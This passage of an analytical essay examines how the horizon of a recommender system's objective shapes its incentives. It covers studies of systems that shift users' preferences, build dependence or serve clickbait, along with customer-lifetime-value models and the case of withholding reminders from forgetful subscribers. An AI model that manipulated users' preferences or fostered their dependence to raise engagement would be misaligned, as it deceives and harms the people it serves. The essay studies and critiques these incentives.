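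The last two columns come from systems trained with a penalty for departing from "safe shifts", which are changes in preference that the designers are willing to trust. Carroll and colleagues used two: no change at all, and the change that a random feed would produce. For each, the penalty is the gap between how much users engage with the content now and how much they would have engaged with it under the safe preferences. After some algebra, the system maximises

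$$\text{engagement now} + \nu_1 \times \text{engagement under initial preferences} + \nu_2 \times \text{engagement under random-feed preferences}$$

where ν₁ and ν₂ set the strength of the two penalties. The experiment gave all three terms equal weight.

Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight. That is fair compared with the myopic system without a penalty, since engagement falls by 7.5%, from 5.71 to 5.28. But a firm already running the long-horizon system would lose 30%, which few product teams would consider slight.

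The penalised systems were trained on the sum in the last row, so their high totals mainly confirm that the penalty works as designed. The researchers also don't claim that the safe shifts are the right standard. Someone who discovers jazz through a recommender has departed from both safe shifts, and the system would be penalised for it. Still, the long-horizon system improved more than the myopic one once the objective gave weight to people's earlier preferences.

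All of these users are simulated, and Carroll and colleagues deliberately chose a setting in which a long-horizon system would act on its incentive to change them. They note that such a system might not do so in real settings.

### Goods that create their own demand

Sellers of addictive goods face the same choice between profit now and a more profitable customer later. Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, describe a consumer whose past use of a good builds up a stock, S. In its simplest form, the stock changes according to

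$$\frac{dS}{dt} = C - \delta S$$

where C is current consumption and δ is the rate at which the effects of past consumption fade. By their definition, a person is potentially addicted to a good if consuming more of it now leads the person to consume more later. With a harmful good, a larger stock makes any given amount of use less satisfying, but makes one more unit more valuable. A heavy smoker may enjoy smoking less than before and want the next cigarette more. If this effect is strong enough, there is a threshold above which consumption keeps growing and below which it falls to zero.

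This undermines the repeat-dealing argument, which depends on harmed customers leaving, because the customers harmed most may be the least likely to leave.

*An Empirical Analysis of Cigarette Addiction* (Becker, Grossman and Murphy, 1994) applied the theory to cigarettes. The theory implies that a monopolist who looks ahead may set a low price at first to create later demand. Suppose a good costs nothing to make, and people buy 10 − p units today at a price of p. Tomorrow they would buy 10 − p units again, plus one more for every unit they bought today.

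| Seller's view | Price today | Profit today | Price tomorrow | Profit tomorrow | Total, with γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts today only | 5.00 | 25.0 | 7.50 | 56.3 | 75.6 |
| Counts tomorrow too | 0.65 | 6.0 | 9.68 | 93.7 | 90.3 |

The forward-looking seller gives up 19 today because every extra sale creates a habit that it can charge for tomorrow. A seller that considers only one period has no reason to do this. It still benefits tomorrow from any habit its sales create, but only by luck.

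The buyers in this example don't anticipate their habit, whereas Becker and Murphy's consumers count the future cost of a habit as part of the price. Triviza (2024), in *Optimal pricing scheme for addictive goods*, compares these two kinds of buyer. The seller's best contract for buyers who anticipate their habit is a fixed fee plus a price per unit. For those who don't, it is a fixed fee with the first units priced below cost and later ones above it, which she calls "bargain then rip-off".

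Data on smoking fit the demand side of this theory. Becker and colleagues found that lower past and future prices both raise current smoking, and that smokers respond almost twice as much to a price change in the long run as in the short run. A cigarette company that judged a price cut by its immediate effect on sales would miss nearly half of its long-run effect. Pareschi and Lopez (2024), in *Curbing Habit Formation*, estimated a model of competing cigarette firms, using large tax changes and a policy that forced about 40% of products off the market. They found significant addiction and brand loyalty, and argue that this dependence gives firms a reason to consider future demand.

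A low introductory price doesn't prove that a firm is doing this, since Shapiro's honest newcomers also start cheap to build a reputation. The two kinds of firm differ in why their customers return, which you can't tell from the price.

Recommenders can also produce dependence without looking ahead. In *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives*, Livella, Bolis and colleagues (2026) used an approach from computational neuroscience to simulate social media users whose choices combine habit and planning. A short visit could turn into a long one, with harmful after-effects. The recommender gained a point when a user accepted a recommendation and lost one when the user rejected it. Livella and colleagues ran 200 simulations of 100,000 steps for each configuration of user.

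Users for whom most content was addictive usually became addicted, meaning they kept choosing short-term rewards over what was better for them in the long run. Users for whom most content was not addictive gradually left the platform, and few users of either kind settled into moderate use. Adding a module that earned points when users stayed away reduced addiction, but many users then left altogether. Training the two modules together produced more stable moderate use.

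This recommender tracks how well each option has done recently and does not plan. The experiment therefore supports the worry about engagement as an objective, but not the claim that a longer horizon makes the problem worse. It also weakens the case for short horizons, since the most susceptible users became addicted even though the system had no incentive to addict them.

### Whether real systems can find these strategies

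Simulated recommenders learn under far easier conditions than real ones. Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation has three options and a session of thirty steps, and its users never leave. They also chose a simple form of Q-learning because, unlike the deep-learning versions that platforms use, it provably converges towards the best policy. On a real platform, the effect of one recommendation on someone's opinions may take months to appear, among thousands of other influences. Google needed specially designed experiments to detect even ad blindness. An ordinary feed might never learn to polarise people and then serve them, even if doing so would increase its total reward.

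This objection is serious and probably rules out some of the more elaborate strategies for now. But designers can make the problem much easier by building in an assumption about how long-term value arises. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) describes how Spotify's team did this for its sixty-day podcast system. They began with a general reinforcement learning model and then assumed that recommendations create long-term value mainly by forming "item-level listening habits", meaning habits of returning to a particular show. This assumption makes a delayed reward learnable, but it also excludes any strategy that works by changing a listener's taste across many shows.

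*Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes how Pinterest's engineers analysed past behaviour on the site and built rewards for outcomes further ahead, including a user's adoption of uses beyond their established interests. In A/B tests the new rewards improved engagement and retention, and Pinterest has deployed them in several parts of its product. This rewards a system for getting people to use Pinterest for more things. Many users may welcome that, since someone who came for recipes may enjoy planning a garden, but engagement and retention would rise whether or not they welcomed it.

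A system can also find a profitable change in its users by accident and then preserve it. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomised field experiment on a platform's temporary campaign for the public good. The campaign changed what people engaged with, and the recommender learned from their behaviour and reallocated their feeds. Engagement stayed higher after the campaign ended. The researchers attribute this to the algorithm's learning as well as to any persuasion by the campaign, and they suggest that platforms could deliberately use similar campaigns to find people's latent preferences. It is hard to tell from engagement whether such a campaign uncovers a preference or creates one.

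Simulated users may weaken the objection further, because a system can be trained on them without waiting months for a reward. In their 2022 experiment, Carroll and colleagues trained a model of users on 7,500 logged sessions of ten choices each, then trained a long-horizon recommender entirely against that model. On the original simulated users, the recommender achieved engagement of 6.40, still above the myopic system's 5.71, but scored −1.24 by users' initial preferences. It had learned from the logs alone how to shift preferences. However, the logs came from users who followed a fixed rule, and what the feed showed them varied a good deal at random. Carroll and colleagues expect that real people would require much more data, and more varied data.

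Newer simulations use language models to play the users. *SimUSER* (2025) gave fifty such users a feed that recommended only action and horror films, then asked them to rate 500 randomly chosen films. They tended to give higher ratings to the genres they had been shown, particularly after more than twenty pages of recommendations. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026) adds long-term memory and periodic reflection, so that a simulated user's preferences can change while keeping some of their history. These users are more lifelike than users modeled as directions on a circle, but a language model may produce the expected drift because its training text describes people behaving this way. *SimUSER* calls for further validation. A recommender trained on such users would learn whatever changes them, and some of what it learned might not work on real people.

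## The case that changing the horizon trades one kind of manipulation for another

A recommender can get a click by misleading someone about an article, or it can spend weeks turning that person into someone who clicks more. A longer horizon weakens the incentive for the first strategy and strengthens it for the second. Carroll and colleagues analysed this trade-off in 2024 and concluded that no change of horizon is guaranteed to remove every incentive to influence people.

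### What a longer horizon changes

A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible. If a form of influence takes twenty conversations, a system whose training covers only five can never carry it out, so it can't learn that the influence works. The shorter horizon therefore rules out both manipulation and teaching that take that long.

A longer horizon also makes slow influence worthwhile. Carroll and colleagues imagine a user, Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories. The system earns 10 in every period in which it leaves him alone. It loses 100 the first time it shows him a conspiracy video, because he hates it, but the video converts him, and each later one earns 100. Over two periods, converting Bob earns a total of 0, compared with 20 for leaving him alone. Over three, it earns 100, compared with 30. At any horizon longer than two periods, the highest-earning policy therefore converts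 Bob, although the original Bob would never want to see such videos, even if he came to believe them.

The third effect works in the user's favour, because a system with a longer horizon can account for delayed harms, such as the loss of trust that follows clickbait. In Carroll and colleagues' version of that case, a system that looks ahead serves real news instead. But if the interaction has a known end, the best policy is to serve clickbait at the last step, when losing the user's trust has no later consequences. A firm that can predict which subscribers are about to leave has the same reason to exploit them, however long its horizon is for everyone else.

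One form of influence can go through all of these stages. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, leaving the user alone gives a reward of 1 per period. Influencing the user gives a reward of −10 in each of the first two periods, then 9, 8, 7 and so on, eventually becoming negative. Influence is the best policy only at horizons of 6 to 15 periods. Lengthening the horizon from 3 periods to 10 would therefore create an incentive to influence the user, and lengthening it further to 20 would remove that incentive. Carroll and colleagues expect many real kinds of influence to follow a simpler pattern, in which they are impossible at short horizons, then possible but not worthwhile, and finally worthwhile.

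### A theorem about long horizons

Carroll and colleagues also prove a general result, Theorem 1, for a simplified world with a finite number of possible situations and no chance events. A person has two possible states of mind, the original one and a changed one. The system can reach a point where it can trigger the change, which is permanent. The objective scores each moment by how the person evaluates it at the time.

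According to the theorem, if the system can get more reward per period, on average, from the changed person than it ever could from the unchanged one, then every optimal policy changes the person once the horizon is long enough. As with user tampering, this is because the system gives up reward once to make the change and gains from it in every later period.

The theorem doesn't specify how long the horizon has to be, which could be a week or a century, and it doesn't show that training would find the optimal policy. It also depends heavily on the assumption that the change is permanent. If people drifted back to their old views, the system would have to influence them repeatedly and might never recover the reward it gave up to do so. Like the definition of an influence incentive, the theorem doesn't distinguish good changes from bad ones.

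### Three strategies compared

In their appendix, Carroll and colleagues describe a recommender that can use either clickbait or addiction, and warn that lengthening the horizon to remove clickbait may introduce addiction. Some invented figures show how narrow the safe range of horizons between them can be. Honest service yields a measured reward of 1 every period. Clickbait yields 1.5 in the first period and 0.6 in each later one. Building dependence yields 0.5 in each of the first three periods and 2 in each period after that.

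| Strategy | γ = 0 | γ = 0.6 | γ = 0.8 | γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest service | 1.0 | **2.5** | 5.0 | 10.0 |
| Clickbait | **1.5** | 2.4 | 3.9 | 6.9 |
| Building dependence | 0.5 | 2.1 | **6.3** | **15.9** |

Multiplying each total by 1−γ makes the strategies easier to compare. Honest service is then worth 1, clickbait 1.5 − 0.9γ, and dependence 0.5 + 1.5γ³. Honest service beats clickbait only if γ is above about 0.56, and beats dependence only if γ is below about 0.69, so it is the best strategy only for effective horizons between about 2.3 and 3.3 periods. If a firm started with a myopic system and lengthened its horizon past this range, the system would switch from clickbait to honest service and then to dependence, which is worse than clickbait.

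The range of γ in which honest service is best depends on how quickly people become dependent. If it takes ten periods, the upper limit is about 0.90. If it takes two, the limit is 0.58, which leaves almost no range. If it takes one, honest service is never best, because clickbait does better below about 0.42 and dependence does better above it. A product usually has customers who become dependent at all these speeds. A γ that protects someone who forms habits slowly may be far too high for someone who forms them in a week, and to set γ correctly for each, the firm would have to know in advance how quickly they form habits.

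### Whose judgment counts

Converting Bob raises the total score because the objective counts the ratings he gives after he is converted. If it counted only the original Bob's ratings, every conspiracy video would lower the score by 100, and no horizon would make showing them worthwhile. Carroll and colleagues therefore attribute the problem to whose judgment the objective counts, and treat the horizon as a useful but imperfect way to limit the damage.

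Recommenders usually score each outcome by the preferences a person has at the time, because those preferences determine what they click. Carroll and colleagues call this real-time reward. It can even favour changes that nobody wants. In one example, a person at first rates being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0. Once changed, they rate the same options at 25 and 20. They would rather be left alone both before and after the change, but the system gets more reward by influencing them, because the change raises their ratings of both options.

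The obvious remedy is to count someone else's judgment. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, including real-time reward, and several fail on a case they adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In this case, a character named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy, but he will hate it if he becomes one.

| Objective | Whose judgment it counts | How it fails |
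|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Converts Bob if the horizon is long enough |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Converts Bob even with a horizon of one period |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Locks in early views, and pushes Derek into poetry |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the system | Gives up on helping people develop further, and still pushes Derek into poetry |
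| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, but the system may not alter how they develop | Often allows only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person now, about the next step only | Serves clickbait, and rules out useful planning |
| Privileged reward | One version of the person, chosen by the designers | Depends on a contestable choice, and can push people away from the chosen version |
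| ParetoUD | Every version of the person that could come about | Often allows only inaction |

Final reward resembles ordinary RLHF because raters judge a reply after reading it. Waiting longer for that judgment, as in Liang and colleagues' hindsight training, can worsen manipulation if the assistant can change what people want, because it has more time to influence them.

Initial reward avoids that problem but creates another. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a therapy chatbot that learns at the outset what its user, Charlie, wants. If Charlie endorses an unhealthy pattern of thought then, the chatbot has an incentive to encourage it for as long as they talk, even if he would otherwise have come to question it.

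The most cautious objective, ParetoUD, allows a policy only if every version of the person considers it at least as good as the system doing nothing. From those policies, it picks one that can't be made better for one version without being made worse for another. This works for Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, because every version of Taylor agrees that staying stuck is the worst outcome. It works badly for Bob's feed because the two versions of Bob disagree about everything, so the system may do nothing.

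No formula can solve this for every case, because two cases can be mathematically identical and still call for opposite answers. Carroll and colleagues keep Bob's numbers but change the story. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out. She hates the nudge, but once she has exercised she is glad of it and wants more. Many people would want the system to nudge Diana but leave Bob alone, yet an objective based only on the numbers has to treat them alike.

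Some later work tries to judge the change itself. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that designers should govern how people's preferences develop, so that changes are free of manipulation and people endorse them on reflection. This is a sensible aim, but it requires knowing why someone changed. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), a study of people whose moral preferences shifted over time, also argues that a developer should follow some changes and ignore others, and can't choose the right technique without understanding what caused them. A click log records that Bob now watches conspiracy videos, but not whether he was persuaded or worn down. Asking him doesn't entirely solve the problem because, as Kanwal and Tran point out, questions also shape preferences. People favour a medical treatment described by its survival rate, for example, over the same treatment described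 by its death rate.

### Users who do what they don't want to do

Even if nobody's preferences change, behaviour may be a poor guide to them. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares an online platform to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips. The guest may have loved them, or may be hoping the host will move the bowl. A well-meaning host who refills it because the guest ate so much could make things worse.

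Their model divides each user into an impulsive decision-maker and a considered one, and takes the considered one's preferences to be what the person really wants. The user looks at a stream of items. After each item there is a probability p that the impulsive side wants another, and the user then carries on without thinking. They call p the content's moreishness. The considered side gets an average value of v from each item, and after each one there is a probability q that it is still interested. Every item also uses up time worth W elsewhere. The expected length of a session, T, and the user's expected benefit, S, are

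$$E[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p} \qquad\qquad E[S] = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

The first term in each formula covers the part of the session that the user wanted, and the second covers the overrun. The user's considered side knows that the user tends to overrun, and stays away altogether if the expected benefit of a visit is negative.

If v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.8 (invented figures), a user looks at 5 items and gains 10 when the content has no moreishness. At p = 0.5, the session lasts 6 items and the user gains 9. At p = 0.9, it lasts 14 items and the user gains only 1. Engagement peaks at 15 items, where the user gains nothing. If the content is any more moreish, the user quits "cold turkey" and engagement drops to zero without warning.

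This platform tries to make its users happy but fails because it treats long sessions as evidence of happiness, so the conflict would remain even if the firm had no interest in profit. Counting future visits wouldn't help much. It would give the platform a reason to stop just short of driving users away, but no reason to benefit them more than that, because in this model a user who gains 1 from each visit comes back as reliably as one who gains 10.

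Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximising engagement gives users nearly the greatest possible benefit if no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. When the content that maximises engagement differs from the content that benefits users most, it must either be more moreish or hold people's interest for longer while giving them less value per item, like a long series of instructional videos when one short video would have done. They compare the good case to salad and the bad one to chips. A platform can't tell from session lengths which case it is in.

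Their model also leaves out addiction, since past use never changes the user. Adding it could make matters worse. Suppose heavy use leads someone to neglect friends and hobbies, so that an hour away from the platform is worth less and W falls from 1 to 0.5. The user in the example would then tolerate sessions of up to 30 items before quitting. The visits would look more worthwhile only because the rest of the user's life had got worse.

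### Whether people return because they benefit

A defender of long horizons can answer that session length is simply the wrong thing to count, and that a better measure is whether people keep coming back. Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, developed this idea at Meta. In their model, each past visit makes another more likely for a while, and the rate at which a user arrives at time t is

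$$\lambda(t) = \mu + \sum_{t' < t} \left( a_1 b_1 e^{-b_1 (t-t')} + a_2 b_2 e^{-b_2 (t-t')} \right)$$

μ is a baseline rate, and the sum runs over past visits, at times t′. The first term in the brackets is the pull of impulsive enjoyment, and the second is the pull of real usefulness. Their sizes, a₁ and a₂, depend on what the user saw during the visit. Agarwal and colleagues assume that the impulsive pull fades faster (b₁ is larger than b₂). They prove that, under mild conditions, a platform can then separate the two pulls using a record of visits and content, and can recommend what is useful. On synthetic data, these recommendations made users much better off than maximising engagement did.

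The method assumes that impulses fade and usefulness lasts. But a dependent user also feels a lasting pull, so the method would count dependence as usefulness and recommend more of whatever caused it. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that they do not model long-term addictive behaviour. The method could therefore work well for celebrity gossip but fail for dependent users, whom critics of long horizons worry about most.

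Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested whether people's desire to return to a chatbot can change independently of how much they enjoy it. They altered a language model's internal activity to make its replies warmer and more relationship-seeking, or colder and more formal. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk briefly with versions of the model every weekday for four weeks.

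People at first found the warmer versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the difference had shrunk to 4 points. The warmer versions also left people 6 points sadder when conversations ended and increased their intention to seek AI companionship by about the same amount. After four weeks, they had made no detectable difference to emotional or social health.

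Kirk and colleagues also looked at individuals and found that 23% wanted the AI more over the month while liking it less. They treat this as a sign that dependency may be forming, which falls short of a diagnosis. The model's warmth doesn't explain most of these cases, since there was one extra case for every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one. Among those who also discussed personal and emotional topics, there was one for every 11.

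Both sides can use this result. Ratings after a single conversation overstated how much people would like the warm versions later, which supports a longer horizon. But a firm that looked four weeks ahead would still have to decide what to measure. The warm versions would lose most of their advantage if it measured enjoyment, but they would look like a success if it measured people's intention to come back for companionship. Since the horizon is the same in both cases, this is fairly direct evidence that the choice of measure can matter more than the length of the horizon.

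### Replies from the other two views

Defenders of long horizons can object that building dependence looks so profitable in the worked example because its rewards never end. Many of them expect exploitation to wear people out. *Advantage Amplification in Slowly Evolving Latent-State Environments* (2019) models a recommender that chooses between "Chocolate", which engages people now and reduces their engagement later, and "Kale", which does the opposite. If dependence works like Chocolate but more slowly, these defenders can argue for a still longer horizon. Suppose that dependent users bring in a reward of 2 per period for ten periods, then burn out and bring in nothing. At γ = 0.9, building dependence still narrowly beats honest service, by 10.9 to 10. At γ = 0.95, honest service wins by 20 to 15.2. Honest service becomes the better strategy at an effective horizon of about 12 periods.

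This is a good reply if exploited users do burn out and the firm's horizon extends past that point. A ten-period horizon would be long enough to make dependence profitable but too short for the eventual losses to outweigh the gains. *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022), which proposes that recommenders increase long-term engagement by suggesting breaks, argues optimistically that a system can stay relevant to its users only by promoting their wellbeing. It also concedes that someone could use well-timed breaks to "foster addictive habits".

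Those who favour myopic systems can accept nearly all of Carroll and colleagues' analysis and still prefer a short horizon. Clickbait wastes a few minutes and people soon notice it, whereas dependence can last for years and may weaken the judgment that would lead someone to leave. If every horizon allows some manipulation, it is reasonable to choose the one whose harms are smallest and easiest to see. The failure of the other seven objectives arguably strengthens this position, because if nobody can specify which changes in a person are legitimate, a system that can't plan such changes is safer than one that can.

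A myopic tutor can't plan a course, and a myopic coach can't set an unwelcome exercise that only helps next month. Real myopia is also hard to achieve. Carroll and colleagues consider a recommender that always picks the video with the highest predicted watch time for the session, as YouTube's did in 2016. It plans only the next choice. But the length of a session depends on what the system recommends afterwards, so each time engineers retrain it on the data it has produced, its choices come closer to those of a system that plans the entire session. If the predictions are accurate enough, repeated retraining eventually makes the two systems' policies the same. In practice, predictions are often poor and users keep changing, which weakens the effect. Still, a firm that wants a short horizon has to shorten the period its metric covers as well as the period the system plans for.

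### What would settle the disagreement

In the original version of the worked example, building dependence beats honest service by 5.9 at γ = 0.9. People who hold any of the three views can accept this arithmetic, but they disagree about whether real businesses face anything like those payoffs.

The case against long horizons depends partly on whether customer lifetime value tracks benefit to the customer. If customers are worth more to a firm only when the product does them more good, then dependence can't bring in 2 per period while honest service brings in 1, and the strongest argument against long horizons fails. The case also depends on whether and how soon harmed customers leave, because a reward of 2 per period that stops after a few periods is worth much less than one that continues for years.

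A third crux is what AI systems do in practice. The calculation assumes that a system can find the slow strategy and will accept three poor periods to carry it out. Simulated recommenders have done this, but under much easier conditions than those on a real platform. The last crux is whether the law changes the payoff. In the example, expected penalties with a present value above 5.9 would make honest service the most profitable choice at γ = 0.9, without changing the horizon or the customers.

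## Whether customer lifetime value measures benefit to the customer

Firms that look beyond the next sale often use customer lifetime value (CLV). Cowan, Mercuri and Khraishi (2023), in *Modelling customer lifetime-value in the retail banking industry*, trace the term to the marketing scholar Philip Kotler, who in 1974 defined it as the "present value of the future profit stream expected over a given time horizon". This definition counts only profit, though benefit to the customer can raise CLV if it makes the customer stay longer, spend more or cost less to serve.

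### The value of a subscription

The simplest formula is for subscriptions and other contracts, where the firm can see when a customer leaves. Let m be the monthly margin, r the probability that the customer stays from one month to the next (retention), and d the monthly discount rate. The firm earns m now, and a payment next month is worth mr/(1+d) today. The textbook chapter *Customer Lifetime Value* adds up the whole series:

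$$\text{CLV} = m\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\left(\frac{r}{1+d}\right)^t = \frac{m(1+d)}{1+d-r}$$

Customer lifetime value (CLV) is an ordinary discounted objective with γ = r/(1+d), where r is the monthly retention rate and d is the monthly discount rate. CLV therefore equals the monthly margin multiplied by the effective horizon, 1/(1−γ). With retention of 0.95 and a discount rate of 1%, γ is about 0.94 and the horizon is about 17 months.

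The formula assumes that every customer has the same retention rate, which is rarely true. Suppose half of a firm's new customers have a monthly retention rate of 0.95 and half 0.70. The firm keeps 82.5% of them in the first month. A year later, nearly all of the less loyal half have left and monthly retention has risen to 94%, although no individual has become more loyal. *Customer-Base Valuation in a Contractual Setting* (Fader and Hardie, 2010) shows that firms that ignore this sorting effect undervalue their existing customers. In this example, with a margin of 10, the 82.5% average gives a CLV of about 55 per new customer, but the true average is about 100.

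Rising retention can look like growing satisfaction even if it rose only because the customers most likely to cancel had already left. Those who remain include some who like the service and others who have forgotten they pay for it.

### The forgotten subscription

Two hypothetical subscribers each pay 10 a month, all of it margin. Both have a monthly retention rate of 95%, so at a monthly discount rate of 1% each is worth about 168 to the firm. One uses the service every week and values it. The other signed up for a free trial, forgot about it, and would probably cancel if they noticed the payments.

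Now suppose the firm emails both of them every month to remind them what they are paying for. The first subscriber's retention doesn't change. The second's falls to 0.70, and that subscriber's value falls to about 33. How much the reminder costs the firm depends on how far ahead it looks:

| Horizon | Forgetful subscriber's value without reminders | Value with reminders | Cost of reminders to the firm |
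|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 10.00 | 10.00 | 0 |
| 6 months | 51.76 | 28.97 | 22.79 |
| 12 months | 87.61 | 32.18 | 55.43 |
| Unlimited | 168.33 | 32.58 | 135.75 |

A firm that counts only this month's payment has no reason to send or withhold the reminder, but one that maximises lifetime value has a strong reason to withhold it. Reminders cut the forgetful subscriber's lifetime value by four fifths. Even a single reminder would cost the firm about 42 if retention then returned to 0.95.

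The firm can profit from this without changing what anyone wants or believes, so penalising changes in users' preferences would not help the second subscriber. Repeat dealing doesn't help either, because customers don't leave over a harm they never notice.

A customer who is grateful for a reminder might come back later or recommend the firm to friends, and a defender of long horizons could object that the formula leaves out this goodwill. To cover the cost of monthly reminders, however, each forgetful subscriber would have to bring in other business worth 136, or about four fifths of the value of a new subscriber.

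### Customers who leave without saying so

A shop usually can't tell whether a customer has left for good or just hasn't needed anything lately. Marketers estimate this with "buy till you die" models, which assume that a customer makes purchases for a while and then stops permanently, at a moment the firm can't observe. *Estimating Individual Customer Lifetime Values with R* (Meierer, Bachmann and colleagues, 2026) explains the best-known of these models, Pareto/NBD. Each active customer buys at random times at an average rate λ and becomes inactive at a rate μ. Both rates differ between customers, and the model estimates their distribution across the customer base.

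If a customer's two rates were known, the probability that the customer is still active after a silence of length s would be

$$P(\text{active}) = \frac{1}{1+\frac{\mu}{\lambda+\mu}\left(e^{(\lambda+\mu)s}-1\right)}$$

If two customers have each bought nothing for six months and both have a dropout rate μ of 0.05 a month, the one who used to buy once a month has about a 4% chance of still being active. The one who used to buy twice a year has about a 62% chance. A related model, BG/NBD, simplifies the calculation by assuming that customers can drop out only immediately after a purchase.

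For each customer, Pareto/NBD uses the number of purchases, the date of the latest one and how long the firm has observed the customer. A second model, usually Gamma-Gamma, estimates the customer's average spend per purchase. CLV is the discounted expected number of future purchases multiplied by the expected spend per purchase. In their basic form, these models require only a customer number, a date and an amount for each transaction, so their inputs include no information about whether a purchase benefited the customer.

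CLV is probably a better guide to what customers value when they buy from a shop than when they subscribe, because people who forget about a subscription keep paying for it. Repeated purchases at least show that the customer kept deciding to buy. They don't show that the customer was glad afterwards, and a compulsive shopper who buys every day would have a high CLV.

### Why big spenders dominate

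Machine learning models can use much more information. *A Deep Probabilistic Model for Customer Lifetime Value Prediction* (Wang, Liu and Miao, 2019) describes one designed at Google to predict what new customers will spend after their first purchase. Many customers never buy again, while a few spend hundreds of times as much as others. Standard training penalises the square of each error, so errors on those few customers can dominate training and make it unstable.

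Wang and colleagues' neural network instead predicts three numbers for each customer: the probability p of buying again, and the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the logarithm of later spending. (This μ has nothing to do with the one in Pareto/NBD.) Working with logarithms makes the model treat a prediction that is half the true amount about equally seriously whether the customer spent 20 or 20,000. The expected spend is then

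$$E[\text{spend}] = p \times e^{\mu+\sigma^2/2}$$

In an invented example, 40% of customers return, their median spend is 20, and σ is 1.5. Their mean spend is then about 62, because a few spend far more than 20. The top tenth of returning customers, who are only 4% of all customers, bring in 59% of the revenue. Wang and colleagues cite a similar concentration in the familiar rule that a fifth of customers account for four fifths of sales. *OptDist* (2024), which predicts customer value on a financial platform, describes this modeling approach as commonly used.

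When revenue is this concentrated, a firm gains most by correctly identifying its biggest spenders. Wang and colleagues recommend judging a model on how well it ranks customers by value, and suggest using its predictions to choose who gets exclusive deals, loyalty rewards and "white glove" service. This may be harmless at a furniture shop, but some of a gambling company's biggest spenders may be people who can't stop gambling.

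Some models use signs of how customers feel. Wang and colleagues list returned goods and indicators of service quality among possible inputs. Cowan and colleagues at NatWest Group describe a model, used by a large UK lender, whose data include complaints. But such information matters only insofar as it helps predict the customer's value to the firm. The lender's model defines that value as revenue, such as interest, minus costs, including debts the lender expects not to recover.

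Customer lifetime value can be high for a customer who is struggling. Suppose a credit card holder carries a debt of 3,000 at 24% interest, and so pays the bank 720 a year. If the bank's expected losses and other costs from the debt come to 300 a year, the debt adds 420 to the customer's annual value. A default would lower that value, but the measure leaves out any years of anxiety and skipped meals the customer goes through to avoid one.

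### Rewarding a quicker return

Recommender systems can maximise a lifetime measure directly instead of predicting it. Zhang, Zhao and Huzhang (2022), in *Exploit Customer Life-time Value with Memoryless Experiments*, did this at Alibaba for a shopping app's notifications. They defined a customer's lifetime value as the number of notifications the customer would click before turning them off. If a day's notifications bring r clicks and the customer keeps them on with probability p, the total is r/(1−p), which is the subscription formula without interest.

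Suppose sending five messages a day brings 0.5 clicks per person but makes 4% of people turn notifications off each day, while sending two brings 0.3 clicks and makes only 1% turn them off. Sending two brings fewer clicks a day but more over a customer's lifetime, 30 rather than 12.5. Zhang and colleagues' system chose when to send messages on the same principle, and it raised lifetime value by 10% when the app adopted it. People who would otherwise get an advert in the middle of a meeting probably benefit too.

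This result supports longer horizons, but the method assumes that customers who keep notifications on don't change from one day to the next. It therefore can't represent a customer who gradually becomes unable to ignore notifications.

Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, goes further and rewards its recommender for bringing people back sooner. Cai, Zuo and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System*, defined the objective as minimising

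$$\sum_{i=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{\,i-1}\, T_i$$

where T is the time between the end of one session and the start of the next. The system decides how much weight to give to eight predictions about each video, such as whether the user will watch it for long, like it or share it, and then shows the six videos with the highest scores. It also receives some reward for watch time and interactions, because the time until someone returns is a slow and noisy signal.

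Cai and colleagues tested the effect of the horizon in a simulator built from Kuaishou's logs. With a basic version of the system, users returned after 2.00 days on average at γ = 0 and after 1.96 days at γ = 0.9. Further improvements to the method reduced this to 1.89 days, so most of the gain came from better learning rather than the longer horizon.

The live system used γ = 0.95, an effective horizon of 20 sessions. After about a hundred days, people were opening the app 0.45% more often than under a standard method of tuning the recommender, and the number of daily users was 0.2% higher. Kuaishou had more than 300 million daily users, who spent an average of 128 minutes a day on the app, according to *KuaiRand* (2022). An increase of 0.2% is therefore about 600,000 more people a day.

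Cai and colleagues write that retention "reflects user satisfaction", but in their live test they measured only how often people came back. Under their objective, a shorter gap between visits always counts as better, even for someone who already opens the app every hour out of compulsion.

A later system does provide some evidence about satisfaction. Xue, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *AURO*, also rewarded quick returns and tested their system for two weeks on a short-video platform with an average of 25 million active users a day. Compared with Cai and colleagues' method, it slightly raised the share of people who came back over seven days and reduced negative reactions to videos by about 1.9%. We would expect both changes if better recommendations were bringing people back. However, people can dislike fewer videos and still regret the time they spent watching.

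According to the platform's figures in the same study, a user's average chance of returning the next day could be as low as 70% one week and as high as 81% the next. A change in people's routines can therefore move retention far more than any of these systems did.

### Who gets a call, and who is left alone

Firms use customer lifetime value to decide how much to spend on keeping each customer. Meierer and colleagues mention personalised service for the most valuable customers and less marketing for unprofitable ones. Firms also make "save" offers, such as a discount or a free gift, to customers who seem likely to leave.

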